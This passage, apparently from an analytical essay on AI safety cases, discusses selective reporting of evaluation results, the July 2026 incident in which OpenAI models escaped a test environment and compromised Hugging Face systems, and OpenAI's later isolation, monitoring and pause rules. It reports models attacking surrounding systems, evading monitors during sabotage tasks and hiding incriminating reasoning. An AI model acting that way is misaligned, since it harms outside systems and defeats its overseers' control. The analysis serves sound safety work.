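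The plan should also specify the follow-up tests and how the developer will combine their results. If one reassuring result is enough to cancel an alarm, the plan has to fix the number of tests, because the table above shows the effect of leaving it open. The developer should publish all results, including those from tests it later considers faulty.

Even the software version can affect a model's score. When Anthropic updated its set of virology questions, Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic reported both sets of scores and considers the differences meaningless. They don't matter here because every score is far above the experts' average. But if a model scored close to a cutoff, someone who could choose the version afterward could determine which side of the cutoff the model fell on.

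Developers should check how reliable a follow-up test is before letting it cancel an alarm. They could run it on models they know have the dangerous skill, such as password-locked models, and count how often it misses the skill. A test that misses it 10 percent of the time shouldn't overrule one that misses it 1 percent of the time just because it looks more realistic.

The same discipline applies to surveys. Suppose that 11 of 16 employees give a reassuring answer and the company asks only the other five to reconsider. The number of reassuring answers can then rise but can't fall. To avoid this, the company could ask all 16 the same follow-up question, or decide beforehand that the first answers count.

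These measures only stop the developer from choosing among the results to make an uncertain judgment look better; they do not create an upper bound.

### The isolation of a test environment

In July 2026 OpenAI models left a test environment that the company had assumed was isolated, and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face.

Isolation is supposed to be a bound of the most useful kind. If nothing inside the environment can affect anything outside it, then the testers don't need to know what the model can do or what it will try:

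$$\text{effects of the model} \subseteq \text{the test environment}.$$

The motor's top speed limited the robot regardless of its software, but isolation enforced by software works only if the model can't break that software. The tests were meant to measure how good the models were at breaking into computers, so the safety of the tests depended on assuming an upper limit on the ability being measured.

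A developer should build a test environment for the abilities it can't rule out in an AI system, even if it doesn't expect the system to have them. Suppose an engineer measures the top speed of a robot with an unknown motor by running it for three seconds in a hall, toward a wall 8 meters away. The test is safe if the robot can go no faster than 2 meters per second, but at 4 meters per second it would hit the wall during the measurement. The engineer therefore has to choose a hall long enough for the highest speed the motor might reach.

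OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were also running with reduced safeguards at the time, so that the tests could show their full ability. Good elicitation requires this, but it means that a developer who tests thoroughly removes one layer of protection just when they depend on another. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products, which weren't in place during the test, would have prevented the incident.

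After the incident, an outside expert told Fortune (2026) that it was unclear whether the models' actions already met OpenAI's definition of the Critical threshold, which refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Nobody can show that a model is below the threshold if it is unclear whether an actual event meets the definition.

OpenAI has since used the hardest of the original tasks to test whether models will attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted this in 56 percent of the simulated tests, and Astra in none. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better in situations like these. However, an isolation argument has to hold whatever the model tries, so it cannot rest on evidence about what the model tends to do.

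In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low", from "very low" for earlier models. It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that "low" was still right for Fable 5.2. Anthropic deserves credit for the change, but neither label has a number attached, so outsiders can't calculate how much the estimate moved.

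### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases

OpenAI's first changes, in August 2026, were to redesign its isolation controls so that the failure of one component would not by itself give a model access to the internet or to other internal networks. It also expanded its monitoring. Staff are expected to pause the work if the monitors report a likely violation of a critical boundary and staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the report is a false alarm. This applies the precautionary rule to individual alerts.

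In its September guidelines, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Safety cases usually support a decision to release a product, but the July incident happened inside the company, so a safety case prepared only at release would have come too late.

The journalist 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After a team writes its safety case, someone who did not help write it looks for flaws and estimates the risk separately in a dissenting report. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

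The dissenting report and the veto make selective reassurance harder, because one unconvinced reviewer can stop the run. But the reviewers all work for OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in continuing. The guidelines also give internal oversight bodies access to the safety case, and give auditors enough access to check its claims.

Another requirement is directly relevant to what went wrong in July. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company has to activate a plan to pause every affected training run. To follow this rule, the company has to know which assumptions its safety case depends on. The Ariane 5 engineers had no list of their assumptions, so nobody noticed when a new trajectory made one of them false.

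OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, and the company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

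OpenAI no longer relies on isolation alone, then, and has prepared for it to fail. The time available to a model that gets out is

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + 35 \text{ seconds}.$$

Only the last term has a firm limit, and stopping a model in 35 seconds makes little difference if it has gone undetected for a day. An automatic stop makes the decision nearly instant, but detection depends on the monitors. OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra could sometimes evade them when told to carry out sabotage. It also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

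At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers adopt common thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before building anything more capable. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. It has not yet said where the threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass.
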